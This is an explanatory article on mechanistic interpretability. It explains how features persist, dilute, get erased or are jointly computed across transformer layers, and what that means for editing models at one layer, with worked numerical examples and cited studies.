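# Features carried in the residual stream and features computed by several layers

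## What does it mean for a feature to be carried, or to be built by several layers?

Most large language models, including the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, are transformers. A transformer is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token. A stack of layers updates these vectors one layer after another, and the last layer yields a prediction of the next token. GPT-3 has 96 layers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks compute their outputs, can read many properties of a text from these vectors, such as its topic, the mood of a review, or whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. They can often read the same property at many layers in a row.

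There are two broad explanations for a feature's presence at a given layer. One earlier layer may have computed it and written it to the residual stream, and later layers left it unchanged. Or several layers may each have contributed part of it. Examining a single layer doesn't show which happened, but the difference matters when someone edits the model there, because the edit may change all of the feature or only part of it.

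### The residual stream as a running sum

A layer has two parts. The attention part fetches information from other tokens, usually the ones earlier in the text. The MLP part (short for multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that transforms each token's vector on its own. Neither part overwrites the vector: each computes an output and adds it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the vector that accumulates in this way the residual stream, and describe it as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own and all layers communicate through it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give the formula. In slightly shorter notation, the state after layer $L$ is

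$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} (a_k + m_k),$$

where $h_0$ is the token's embedding (the vector with which it enters the first layer), $a_k$ is the output of the attention part of layer $k$, and $m_k$ is the output of its MLP part.

The terms of this sum are not independent, because layer $k$ computes its outputs from a stream that already contains everything layers 1 to $k-1$ have added. An early layer can therefore influence the final state both directly, through its own term in the sum, and indirectly, by changing what later layers add. The main reason it is hard to tell a carried feature from a jointly computed one is that both effects can be present.

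Apart from rounding, the sum is exact. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), a study of small language models, captured both outputs of every layer and compared their total with the measured change in the stream. The median relative error was about one part in ten million. (The check needs 32-bit numbers. At lower precision, rounding swamps the small differences between large vectors.)

A layer reads the stream by multiplying it by a weight matrix, which picks up some directions and ignores others, and writes by adding a vector to the stream. A later layer therefore receives an earlier layer's output only if it reads along the directions in which the earlier one wrote. *Talking Heads*, an analysis of two language models, found that the models use small subspaces of the stream as channels, where earlier layers write features and later layers read them.

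Before each read, layer normalisation rescales the vector to a standard size. In the update that *Multi-Gate Residuals* (2026) describes as widely adopted, $x_{l+1} = x_l + F(\mathrm{LN}(x_l))$, $F$ receives a normalised copy while the stream stays unnormalised. For a fixed input, normalisation is a linear map times a single number, so Elhage and colleagues merge the linear map into the neighbouring weights and leave normalisation out of their equations. Because of that single number, a layer receives each component scaled relative to the size of the whole stream, so an addition of length 4 is larger after normalisation in a stream of length 20 than in one of length 100. An edit that changes the stream's length also slightly rescales everything else that the next layer reads.

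Some current models don't simply add each layer's output to the residual stream. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on a family of models from DeepSeek, describes hyper-connections, which widen the stream into several parallel ones and mix them with a learned matrix at every layer. *Loopback Transformer* (2026) compares hyper-connections with ordinary addition and with attention residuals, in which each block reads a weighted mixture of earlier outputs and the weights depend on the content. Ordinary addition gives every output a fixed coefficient of one, but in the other designs, how much of layer 2's output is still there at layer 20 depends on the coefficients.

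### Features, feature scores and the basic tools

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, usually modelled as a direction in the residual stream and a strength along that direction. This description relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which Barez and colleagues consider a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Researchers have also found representations that no single direction captures. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats the activation vector as a weighted sum of feature directions, with more features than dimensions. The directions then cannot all be perpendicular, so a measurement along one also picks up a little of the others, which is called interference.

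Researchers find features with probes and sparse autoencoders. A probe is a classifier, often a linear one, trained on labelled examples to predict a property from the stream at some layer. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns, without labels, to reconstruct the activations at one site as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry, called a latent, consists of a direction and a rule for how strongly it fires on a given input. Researchers use probes and SAEs only to observe activations, and use ablation or steering to change them. Ablation removes a component, such as the part of the stream along a feature's direction, and steering adds a multiple of that direction to change behaviour. A successful probe shows that the information is present, which Shi and colleagues place near the lower end of their scale of claims about a feature. Explaining what the network does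 with the information requires intervening and measuring the resulting change.

Let $v$ be a feature's direction, scaled to length one. The feature score after layer $L$ is the size of the stream's component along $v$, that is $s_L = v \cdot h_L$. Because the stream is a sum, the score is one too:

$$s_L = v \cdot h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} c_k, \qquad c_k = v \cdot (a_k + m_k).$$

The number $c_k$ is the contribution of layer $k$. It is positive if the layer pushes the stream towards the feature, negative if it pushes the other way, and zero if what the layer adds is perpendicular to $v$. Ablation at layer $L$ replaces $h_L$ with $h_L - s_L v$, and steering replaces it with $h_L + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ is a chosen strength. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a practical survey, points out that researchers can use the same additivity to divide a model's final prediction among its components.

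The contribution $c_k$ doesn't always measure how much of the feature layer $k$ computed. Part of it may be interference from an overlapping feature. An attention output at one token may also be little more than a copy of what an earlier layer computed at another token, in which case the contribution is attributed to the layer that moved the information, not the one that computed it.

### Five ways for a feature to reach the last layer

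In this example, a six-layer model reads a short restaurant review: "The soup was cold, the waiter was rude and we left early." The feature is negative sentiment, with direction $v$, and we look at its score at the final full stop. The numbers are only illustrative.

Suppose layer 2 detects negative wording and adds 4 units along $v$, and layers 3 to 6 add nothing along that direction. Negative sentiment is then a carried feature, because one layer wrote it and the later layers left it unchanged. The same probe direction works from layer 2 to the end.

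A feature is re-encoded if layer 4 reads the 4 units along $v$, writes 4 units along another direction $w$, and cancels the original. The content is still there at layer 6, but a probe along $v$ no longer detects it. If layer 4 leaves the original in place, the stream holds two copies. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, suspect that MLPs often re-encode features, relaying them along a different axis without nonlinear modification.

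An amplified feature starts small, and later layers strengthen it. For example, layer 2 writes 1 unit along $v$, layer 3 reads it and adds 1 more, and layer 4 reads those 2 units and adds 2 more.

The layers can also reach the same total without such a chain. Layer 2 may add 1 unit because of "cold", layer 3 may add 1 because of "rude", and layer 4 may add 2 because the guests left early. Negative sentiment is then a jointly computed feature, because several layers contribute to it without using one another's contributions. Lindsey and colleagues observe that two successive layers are "almost parallel branches" of the network, except that the earlier layer can also influence the later one. Their cross-layer superposition hypothesis is that models use this near-parallel structure to represent features jointly in the outputs of several layers.

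A feature computed in steps is derived from a different feature in an earlier layer. Here layer 2 writes "soup, served cold" along a direction $u$. This doesn't yet establish a complaint, since some soups are meant to be cold. Layer 4 reads it together with the rest of the review, detects that the guest is complaining, and writes 4 units along $v$. Lindsey and colleagues give a real example, a feature for words that indicate uniqueness. Its strongest inputs were features for particular words of that kind in particular contexts.

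| Case | Contributions of layers 1 to 6 along $v$ | Score after layer 6 | What the contributing layers read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carried | 0, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | Layer 2 reads the words |
| Re-encoded | 0, 4, 0, −4, 0, 0 | 0 (and 4 along $w$) | Layer 4 reads the component along $v$ |
| Amplified | 0, 1, 1, 2, 0, 0 | 4 | Layers 3 and 4 read the component along $v$ |
| Jointly computed | 0, 1, 1, 2, 0, 0 | 4 | Layers 2, 3 and 4 read the words |
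| Computed in steps | 0, 0, 0, 4, 0, 0 | 4 | Layer 4 reads the component along $u$ |

The amplified and the jointly computed feature have identical contributions. They differ in whether layer 3 would still have added its unit if layer 2 had added none. Likewise, a feature computed in steps has the same contributions along $v$ as one that layer 4 wrote without help and later layers carried. The contributions therefore show how much each layer added, but not why it added that amount.

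*Functional Depth Is Learned* (2026) measures whether one layer's write changes how later layers compute, including effects that exist only when three or more layers act together. Dependence of this kind is easy to find in trained models. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) removed single features from the residual stream of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, and measured how features in the next MLP's output changed. In 3,765 of 4,096 pairs, the output feature changed by at least two standard deviations. These pairs had ranked highest in an earlier search, so we can infer little from this share about an average pair, but the result makes it hard to assume that layers generally work in parallel.

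A real feature may well combine several of the five cases. For example, two layers might compute it jointly, a third might amplify it, and a fourth might re-encode it.

The boundary between re-encoding and computation in steps also depends on what we choose to count as one feature. In both cases, layer 4 reads one direction and writes another. The only difference is that we count $v$ and $w$ as one feature, but $u$ and $v$ as two.

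### When are features at two layers the same feature?

The oldest answer is that features at different layers are the same if they have the same direction. Directions can be compared across layers because all layers share one residual stream. In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) fitted a single dictionary to the outputs of all 12 layers of BERT, so each entry has the same direction at every layer and only its strength can vary. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) applies the criterion more loosely. It matches each latent in one SAE to the latent in another whose direction has the highest cosine similarity with its own (1 for parallel directions, 0 for perpendicular ones). This needs only the SAEs' weights, not data on when the latents fire.

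By this standard, few features persist across many layers. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) derived steering directions separately at each layer of four models. The cosine between a direction and its counterpart two layers away was about 0.5, and at eight layers away it was close to that of random directions. The exception was a risk-taking persona, which kept a cosine of 0.4 to 0.5 even across 14 to 16 layers. Re-encoding would produce this general decline, but so would a series of different features, all correlated with the same concept, replacing one another.

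Lindsey and colleagues treat features in different layers as the same feature if they fire on the same inputs, even if their directions differ. Their crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder (SAE) that covers several layers at once, gives each latent one activation per input, shared by all layers, and a separate direction for each layer.

The third possibility is to ask for the same causal role. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, make this precise for two SAEs at one site. If $a(x)$ is the activation there, $F$ the rest of the model, and a latent fires with strength $h_j(x)$ along direction $d_j$, then removing the latent changes the output by

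$$e_j(x) = F(a(x) - h_j(x)\,d_j) - F(a(x)).$$

Two latents have the same role to the extent that these changes agree over many inputs. The comparison is less direct for latents at different layers, because $F$ is a different function for each. A latent at layer 2 has more layers after it than one at layer 5, and that difference alone may change the effects of removing it.

A shared description is not enough to show that a feature is carried through the residual stream or built by several layers. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) examined SAEs for all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 and found three latents at different depths with the same label, "references to coffee". The three fired differently on the same text about coffee.

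Two latents can fully meet one of the three criteria and completely fail another. Suvorikova and colleagues prove this for direction and firing with two small constructions. In the first, one latent represents mild negative sentiment and another represents strong negative sentiment, both along $v$, so their directions are identical but they never fire together. In the second, every activation contains equal amounts of two perpendicular directions, with one latent for each, so the latents always fire together but have no direction in common. Whether two latents also play the same role depends on the later layers. If the rest of the model is linear, causal similarity equals the similarity in firing multiplied by the cosine of the two directions after the model has transformed them. Perpendicular directions can therefore have the same effect, and nearly parallel ones can have opposite effects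 if later layers discard the large component they share and keep the small one in which they differ.

Yun and colleagues followed one dictionary entry, number 30, through the layers of BERT. At layer 0, the tokens with the highest values were all the word "left", in any of its senses, from a left hand to a family left behind. At layer 2 most of them had the sense of leaving, and at layer 4 all of them did. At layer 4, the value of this one entry separated the verb from other uses with an F1 score of 96.5 per cent, about the same as a version of BERT given extra training for the task. If features are identified by direction, this is one feature that the layers gradually sharpen, but if they are identified by what they fire on, "*left* as a verb" has replaced "the word *left*". Both descriptions are correct. The data don't show whether layers 1 to 4 amplified an early estimate or added independent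 evidence from the context.

Droste and colleagues found on a larger scale that features can be causally linked without having similar directions. They looked for triples in which a feature of the stream after layer 7 and a feature of layer 8's MLP output together predict a feature of the stream after layer 8, then removed the MLP feature to test the link. In 88 per cent of the 38,125 triples with a strong effect, the new stream feature had a cosine below 0.7 with both the old stream feature and the MLP feature. In a larger model, Gemma-3-4B, where they tested only the most promising candidates, the share was 54 per cent. A search by direction therefore overlooks most of the links through which features are computed in steps. The 88 per cent is not the share of features that turn in a new direction, because a new feature that a layer derives from an old one has no reason to be parallel to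 it.

For edits, the causal role is the criterion that ultimately matters. A person who removes negative sentiment at layer 3 wants the components that use negative sentiment to stop receiving it. But the edit acts on one direction at one layer, and it is partial if it changes some of the feature's contributions while others still reach those components. In the restaurant example, the score after layer 3 is 2 for both the amplified feature and the jointly computed one, a probe gives the same reading for both, and layer 4 has not yet added its contribution. Which of the five cases makes an edit at one layer partial?

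## What keeps a feature in the residual stream, and what weakens it?

In a plain sum, a layer's contribution to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer adds a negative amount along the same direction. Removing a feature this way requires weights that the model has to learn, while keeping it requires nothing from later layers.

A feature can still lose influence while its score stays the same, because the stream around it grows.

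### Dilution

Because of normalisation, a layer receives a feature in proportion to its share of the stream, which is the feature score divided by the length (the norm) of the whole vector:

$$r_L = \frac{s_L}{\lVert h_L \rVert}.$$

*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), a study of unusually large activations, makes the same point about the stream as a whole: what the next layer computes depends far more on the stream's direction than on its length. If the length grows by a factor $g$ per layer and no layer changes the feature, its share after $n$ more layers is

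$$r_{L+n} = \frac{r_L}{g^{\,n}}.$$

Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual Stream Norms Grow Exponentially over the Forward Pass*, measured this growth in a range of models. In GPT2-XL, an OpenAI model with 48 layers, $g$ was about 1.045 from layer 5 to layer 41. Suppose layer 5 writes 4 units into a stream of length 100, a share of 4 per cent. By layer 41 the stream's length is about 488, so the share of those 4 units has fallen to 0.8 per cent. At this rate the share halves about every 16 layers. To keep it at 4 per cent, later layers would have to raise the score to 19.5 by adding almost four times what layer 5 wrote.

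A carried feature therefore loses influence as it passes through the layers. For its influence to stay constant, later layers must strengthen it, or the layers that use it must read it with larger weights. Layers could use larger weights for a particular direction, but they don't seem to do so in general. Heimersheim and Turner cite an earlier analysis in which the weights that write to the stream grew with depth, while those that read from it stayed about the same size.

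A feature's score can therefore rise while its influence falls. If the score in the example doubles from 4 to 8 by layer 41, the feature looks amplified in a plot of the scores, even though its share has dropped from 4 to 1.6 per cent.

Some growth is expected because adding an output perpendicular to the stream makes the stream longer. But such an output would need to be about 30 per cent of the stream's length to produce growth of 4.5 per cent, while a parallel output would need to be only 4.5 per cent. Heimersheim and Turner found that uncorrelated outputs would produce far less growth than observed, so the outputs must point partly in the stream's existing direction. They also found that GPT2-XL's attention weights grow with depth at about the same rate as the attention outputs, which suggests that much of the growth is built into the weights.

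Their favoured explanation, which they call a guess, is that normalisation makes it hard to cancel an old feature but easy to shrink its share of the stream by adding larger new ones. A layer reads a normalised copy of the stream, which doesn't contain the stream's length. If the layer detects a feature with a share of 4 per cent, it would have to write −4 units to cancel it when the length is 100, but −5 when the length is 125. Writing every new feature a little larger avoids this problem. However, the stream became shorter with depth in some models from the research group EleutherAI, and those models may be able to predict the length well enough to cancel features.

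Newer models show this kind of growth too. *LayerRoPE* (2026) treats it as a well-known property of transformers that normalise before each layer, and lists several remedies, such as normalising each layer's output as well. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) argues that the growth also weakens the late layers, because they need ever larger outputs to change the vector's direction, and weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, discourages such outputs.

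### Deletion

Elhage and colleagues suspected that some components delete features, a role they called memory management. A transformer has many more neurons and attention outputs than its residual stream has dimensions, so deleting old features would free space for new ones.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found an example in GELU-4L, a small model with four layers. The attention part of a layer consists of several heads, each of which fetches information separately. For the output $b$ of each head and each MLP, they measured how much of it was present in the stream at later points, using the projection ratio

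$$\mathrm{PR}(h, b) = \frac{h \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}.$$

This is the feature score along the direction of $b$, divided by the length of $b$. A value of 1 means the whole output is present, and 0 means none of it is.

On 300 samples of the model's training text, the ratio for the output of one first-layer head stayed close to 1 until the end of the second layer, then fell to 0.12 in the attention part of the third layer. Six of the third layer's eight heads wrote in the opposite direction to that output, and together they removed a median of 90.7 per cent of it.

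These heads might have written the same vector whatever the stream contained. To test this, Janiak and colleagues subtracted the first head's output from the information the six heads fetch, but left it in the rest of the stream. The ratio then stayed at 0.91. They estimate that about 85 per cent of the erasure depends on the heads reading the output they cancel.

If someone removes the first head's output before the third layer, the six heads have little left to cancel and mostly stop writing its negative. The stream after the third layer therefore changes far less than the size of the removed vector would suggest.

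Erasure can also mislead researchers who look at contributions one at a time. In direct logit attribution, they measure how far each component's output points towards a candidate next token, without accounting for later components that erase part of that output. In GELU-4L, the six erasing heads cancelled on average about 61 per cent of the first head's apparent effect on the prediction. On the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the first head appeared to favour "bottom" over "top". But its apparent effect hardly changed when Janiak and colleagues replaced the head's input with unrelated text, so the head wasn't using the prompt to choose between the two words.

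This result comes from one head in one small model, and Janiak and colleagues don't claim more. The projection ratio measures only the original direction, so it would have fallen in the same way if the erasing heads had moved the content to another direction, as in a re-encoded feature.

### Erasing and strengthening at different depths

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked for erasure in much larger models, mainly Llama 3.1 70B, with further tests on other Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models. They ran most of the tests on ten school maths problems. For each layer they compared the output $o$ with the stream $h$ to which the layer adds it, using two measures:

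$$\frac{\lVert o \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \cos(o, h) = \frac{o \cdot h}{\lVert o \rVert \, \lVert h \rVert}.$$

The ratio gives the size of the layer's change, and the cosine gives its direction relative to the existing stream. Csordás and colleagues interpret a negative cosine as erasing, a positive one as strengthening, and a value near zero as writing something new.

In Llama 3.1 70B, the cosine was near zero at the first layer, mostly positive for a while, and then negative for most of the rest of the first half. It turned positive quite abruptly around the middle. At about the same depth, the relative size of the outputs dropped sharply, especially for attention, and it rose again only in the last few layers. The cosines followed a similar pattern in all the models tested.

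The cosine is a summary of the whole vector, so it can't show what happens to any particular feature. Take a set of perpendicular directions that spans the stream, and let $s_i$ be the stream's score along direction $i$ and $c_i$ the layer's contribution along it. Then

$$o \cdot h = \sum_i c_i s_i,$$

and the directions with the largest scores dominate the sum. A layer might add half a unit to each of twenty features with a score of 2, which contributes +20, and take one unit off a component with a score of 100, which contributes −100. The cosine is negative, although the layer strengthened twenty features and only trimmed one. Csordás and colleagues themselves warn that overlapping features complicate the interpretation, and that the cosine doesn't register new features which a layer writes while it erases or strengthens others.

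The relative size of the outputs is easier to interpret, because a layer can't lengthen the stream by a larger fraction than the relative size of its output. Dilution per layer must therefore be small where the outputs are small, as in most of the second half of Llama 3.1 70B. A feature present at the middle of the model has a good chance of keeping most of its share until the last few layers.

The strengthening in the second half seems to fit joint computation better than a chain of amplification, based on an experiment by Csordás and colleagues. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the outputs of later layers changed. Skipping an early layer changed them considerably, but skipping a layer in the second half changed them little, even though the late layers mattered about as much for the model's prediction. They conclude that the late layers do important but mostly independent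 work, refining the prediction of the next token. However, dilution would produce part of this result anyway, because a late layer's output is a small part of the stream and skipping it barely changes the next layer's input.

The same study contains some evidence that deeper models divide similar work among more layers. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the stream of Qwen 2.5 14B from that of Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, as if the larger model took smaller steps through a similar computation. If so, deeper models would use more layers to build a given feature, though this is only one pair of models. They also found no sign that models used later layers more for questions with more reasoning steps. We might expect such an increase if models computed those answers in steps.

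Qwen 3 32B was a partial exception. Its late layers contributed more than its early ones, and until around layer 40, its layers seemed to accumulate information without building on what earlier layers had computed at previous tokens. Such a model would have to carry many features through many layers before using them.

### Models that replace the single sum

Hyper-connections, which mix several parallel streams, usually use four. An attention or MLP part reads a weighted combination of them and adds its output to each in learned proportions. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of Hyper-Connections*, give the coefficient with which the output of part $k$ reaches a later part $j$. In simpler notation it is

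$$\gamma_{jk} = p_j^{\top} M_{j-1} \cdots M_{k+1}\, w_k,$$

where $w_k$ holds the write weights of part $k$, $p_j$ the read weights of part $j$, and each $M$ is a mixing matrix.

For example, suppose there are two streams that don't mix. An early part writes a feature to them with weights 1 and 0.2. A later part that reads with weights 0.1 and 0.9 receives the feature with a coefficient of 0.28, and an even later part that reads with weights 0.8 and 0.1 receives it with 0.82. The feature is weak at the first of these later parts and strong again at the second, although no layer has erased or amplified it.

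Repeated mixing can also amplify old contributions or make them fade if the mixing matrices are unconstrained. *mHC* (2025) presents manifold-constrained hyper-connections, which prevent this by requiring that each matrix have no negative entries and that every row and column add up to 1. Mixing can then move a feature between streams, but the feature's total score over all the streams stays the same. DeepSeek tested this version on models of up to 27 billion parameters and later used it in DeepSeek-V4.

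In *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026) found that the layers of small trained models with four streams read mostly from one stream and wrote mostly to it. From layer 4 onwards, that stream held most of the features that a crosscoder could recover. The streams hardly mixed after the first layers. When the researchers trained a medium-sized model with five of every six mixing matrices fixed so that they did no mixing, its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on the main validation text improved slightly, from 26.22 to 25.93. This collapse onto one stream makes a model behave much like one with a single residual stream. The researchers attribute it partly to all the streams starting as identical copies, and making the copies slightly different reduced it.

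The collapse does not always happen. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, examined DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a released model with 284 billion parameters and 43 layers. A typical attention or MLP part used about two of the four streams. Streams 0 and 1 dominated 32 of the 44 reads in the first half of the model, and streams 2 and 3 dominated 36 of the 42 in the second half. Switching off mixing between the streams in the first 22 layers raised perplexity by 41 per cent, but switching it off in the remaining 21 raised it by only 1.9 per cent. So by about the middle of the model, an early feature probably has to be in the streams that the late layers read if it is to reach them at full strength.

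Some developers have dropped the mixing. Zhang and colleagues found that constrained mixing added little to the performance of a 15-billion-parameter model, and report that Tencent's Hy4-preview omits it. Without mixing, each stream is again a plain sum, and the coefficient depends only on the read and write weights. According to Zhao and colleagues, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has four branches whose gates depend on the data.

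Attention residuals go further and give up the running sum. Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, introduced them to counter dilution. In the full version, as *Depth Memory* (2026) describes it, the model stores the output of every layer, and each later layer reads a fresh weighted average:

$$x_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1} \alpha_{l,i}\, o_i, \qquad \sum_{i=0}^{l-1} \alpha_{l,i} = 1.$$

Here $o_0$ is the token's embedding. The model computes the weights $\alpha_{l,i}$ from normalised outputs, so a large output doesn't automatically get a large weight. A layer can ignore an old feature without erasing it, and a later layer can still use it at full strength.

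Kimi (2026) built Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on this design. According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), its weights became public on 26 July 2026. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model that stores fewer vectors by grouping four consecutive transformer layers into a block and storing the ordinary sum of their outputs as one vector. Later layers can therefore select only whole blocks, not individual layers within them.

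In these designs, an edit at one layer can fail to remove a feature completely, even if only one layer wrote it. With hyper-connections, removing $v$ from one stream leaves any component along $v$ in the other streams. With full attention residuals, removing $v$ from the input of layer 20 changes only what layer 20 reads, because layer 21 reads from the stored outputs, where the feature is intact. To remove it for all later layers, one would have to edit the stored output.

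## How can several layers compute one feature together?

In an ordinary transformer with a single residual stream, the stream after two adjacent layers is

$$h + g_1(h) + g_2\big(h + g_1(h)\big),$$

where $h$ is the stream before them and $g_1$ and $g_2$ are what the two layers add. They would be exact parallel branches if the second layer read $h$. In fact it reads $h + g_1(h)$, so the first layer can influence it. But if the first layer writes only along directions that the second ignores, then $g_2(h + g_1(h)) = g_2(h)$, and the two layers together do what one wider layer would do.

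MLPs are especially easy to divide in this way because an MLP's output is a sum over its neurons. Each neuron reads the stream with its own weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and writes a vector scaled by the result. If we move a neuron to a later layer, the final sum stays the same, provided the neuron's inputs are still in the stream and no layer before that uses its output. Lindsey and colleagues expect such splitting to be quite natural when a model has more layers than a computation has steps.

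Suppose the inputs to a one-step computation are ready after layer 5, and layer 12 is the first to use the result. Any of the six layers in between could do the whole step, or all six could do part of it. A two-step computation is more constrained. To complete "The Louvre is in the capital of", a model might derive Paris and then France. Several layers could share each step, but layers can only derive France this way after earlier layers have derived Paris.

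Trained layers, taken as wholes, are far from parallel. *Functional Depth Is Learned* measures how much one layer's output depends on what an earlier layer wrote:

$$\delta_{12}(h) = g_2\big(h + g_1(h)\big) - g_2(h).$$

In seven trained models from the Pythia, OLMo and Amber families, the typical length of this difference for adjacent layers was between 52 and 80 per cent of the length of the second layer's output. At the start of training, or at the earliest public checkpoint, it was between 30 and 43 per cent. (These are not shares of the output, because the difference can point in another direction than the rest of it.)

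However, a layer writes many features at once, and some may depend on the previous layer while others don't. For a feature with direction $v$, the relevant quantity is $v \cdot \delta_{12}$, which can be zero even if $\delta_{12}$ is long. Dependence between layers may also vary with depth. In Pythia-410M, the dependence among groups of three to six adjacent layers became concentrated in the early part of the model's interior during training. Csordás and colleagues found that the late layers of larger models work mostly independently, so joint computation seems more likely in the first half of a model.

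### One computation scattered over seven layers

In 2024 Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, included cross-layer superposition in a list of project ideas. It thought the phenomenon probably occurs, but asked for specific examples. An example can at least be constructed.

Suppose a text can have any of $m$ properties, such as being about a restaurant or having negative sentiment, and a model has to detect every pair of properties that occur together. A restaurant review with negative sentiment, for instance, is probably a complaint about a restaurant. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 for a property that is present and 0 for one that is absent, a single neuron can compute the AND of the two:

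$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is 1 if both properties are present and 0 otherwise. But a model with one neuron per pair would need 499,500 neurons for a thousand properties.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows how pairs of properties can share neurons. Each neuron adds up a random subset of the properties, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU, so it fires when at least two properties in its subset are present. Its output doesn't show which two. Whether a particular pair is present can be estimated by averaging all the neurons that read both of its members. If both are present, all of these neurons fire. Otherwise, a neuron can still fire because of other properties in its subset, but this happens rarely as long as few properties are present at once.

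With $d$ neurons and $m$ properties, each neuron reads a given property with probability $p = (\log m)^2/\sqrt{d}$. A pair of properties then shares about $dp^2 = (\log m)^4$ neurons, and only a fraction $p$ of these also read a given third property. As $d$ grows, this fraction shrinks, and so does the error. To keep the error below a fixed level, the number of neurons needs to grow only as a power of $\log m$, while the number of pairs grows roughly as $m^2$.

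This guarantee is useful only for very large $m$. The proof uses a number of neurons proportional to $(\log m)^8$. For a thousand properties, $(\log m)^8$ is about 5 million, ten times the number of pairs. When $m$ is small, carefully chosen subsets can work with far fewer neurons, as in the example below.

Hänni and colleagues put all the neurons in one MLP, but we can spread them across the MLPs of many layers. We divide the residual stream into two perpendicular subspaces, one for the properties and one for the pairs, and have every neuron read only from the first and write only to the second. No neuron then changes another's input, so it doesn't matter which layer a neuron is in.

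For example, suppose there are seven properties, A to G, and seven layers whose MLPs have one neuron each. The residual stream has a direction for each property and another for each of the 21 pairs of properties. Each neuron reads four properties, and every pair is read by exactly two neurons. A neuron with output $a$ adds $a/2$ along the direction of each of the six pairs among its four properties. Suppose that only B, "about a restaurant", and E, "negative sentiment", are present.

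| Layer | Properties read | Neuron's output | Score of pair B–E after the layer | Score of pair A–G after the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, E, F, G | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | A, D, F, G | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | A, B, E, G | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | A, B, C, F | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | B, C, D, G | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | A, C, D, E | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 7 | B, D, E, F | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

After layer 7, the pair B–E has a score of 1, ten other pairs have 0.5, and the remaining ten have 0, so a component that uses the result can identify B–E with a threshold of 0.75. But after layer 6, B–E is tied at 0.5 with five other pairs, including A–G, even though neither A nor G is present. A probe for restaurant complaints applied after layer 6 would detect a half-computed feature.

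Layer 3 would write exactly the same vector if A and G were present instead of B and E, and layer 7 would write the same vector for D and F. Only the sum of the two layers' contributions singles out B and E. The same is true of all 21 pairs, because any two of the seven neurons have exactly one pair in common. After layer 4, six of the 21 scores are final, twelve still lack one of their two contributions, and three lack both.

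The example works only if at most two properties are present. With A, B and D present, the pair A–C also gets a score of 1, as high as the three real pairs. Larger versions reduce such errors by averaging over more neurons per pair.

In a real transformer, the layers would not be perfectly independent, because layer 3's output would slightly dilute B and E before layer 7 reads them.

Apollo Research's *Circuits in Superposition* extends the idea from AND gates to whole small networks. It describes how a large network can contain many small ones that share neurons, if only a few of the small networks are in use on any input. The construction matches each layer of a small network to one layer of the large network, but only for convenience. If the large network has more layers, one neuron of a small network could correspond to neurons in a range of layers, and the residual stream in the middle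 of that range might contain many half-computed values.

In the earlier restaurant review, separate layers responded to "cold", "rude" and the early departure, which is a milder case of joint computation. Each layer's contribution makes sense alone as evidence of negative sentiment. In the seven-layer network, a single layer's contribution is ambiguous, and only the sum has a clear meaning. Both examples involve jointly computed features, but only the seven-layer network shares neurons among features across layers, as in cross-layer superposition.

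### What do the later layers read?

In the seven-layer network, every layer reads the properties and none reads the scores of the pairs, so reordering the layers would not change the final stream.

The order of the layers matters when a feature is amplified, because the later layers read the feature itself and add no new evidence about the text. If layer 2 wrongly writes negative sentiment for the "cold" in "a cold beer", a later layer that only amplifies negative sentiment will enlarge the error. When several layers compute sentiment together, each reads the words themselves, so the other layers' contributions may outweigh the error.

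The order also matters when layers compute a feature in steps. The layer that writes France reads Paris, so Paris must already be in the stream.

A simple first test is to compare the direction each layer writes in with the direction of the final feature. If the earlier layer writes mostly perpendicular to the feature, and the later layer depends on that output, the model computes the feature in steps. If both layers write along the feature's direction, either the later layer amplifies the feature or the two layers compute it jointly.

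To tell whether a feature is jointly computed or amplified, one can remove the earlier layer's contribution from the later layer's input only, as Janiak and colleagues did with the erasing heads in GELU-4L, and measure how much the later layer writes along $v$. This amount stays the same if the feature is jointly computed and falls if it is amplified.

| | The later layer's contribution depends on the earlier layer's | It doesn't depend on it |
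|---|---|---|
| The earlier layer writes along $v$ | Amplified | Jointly computed |
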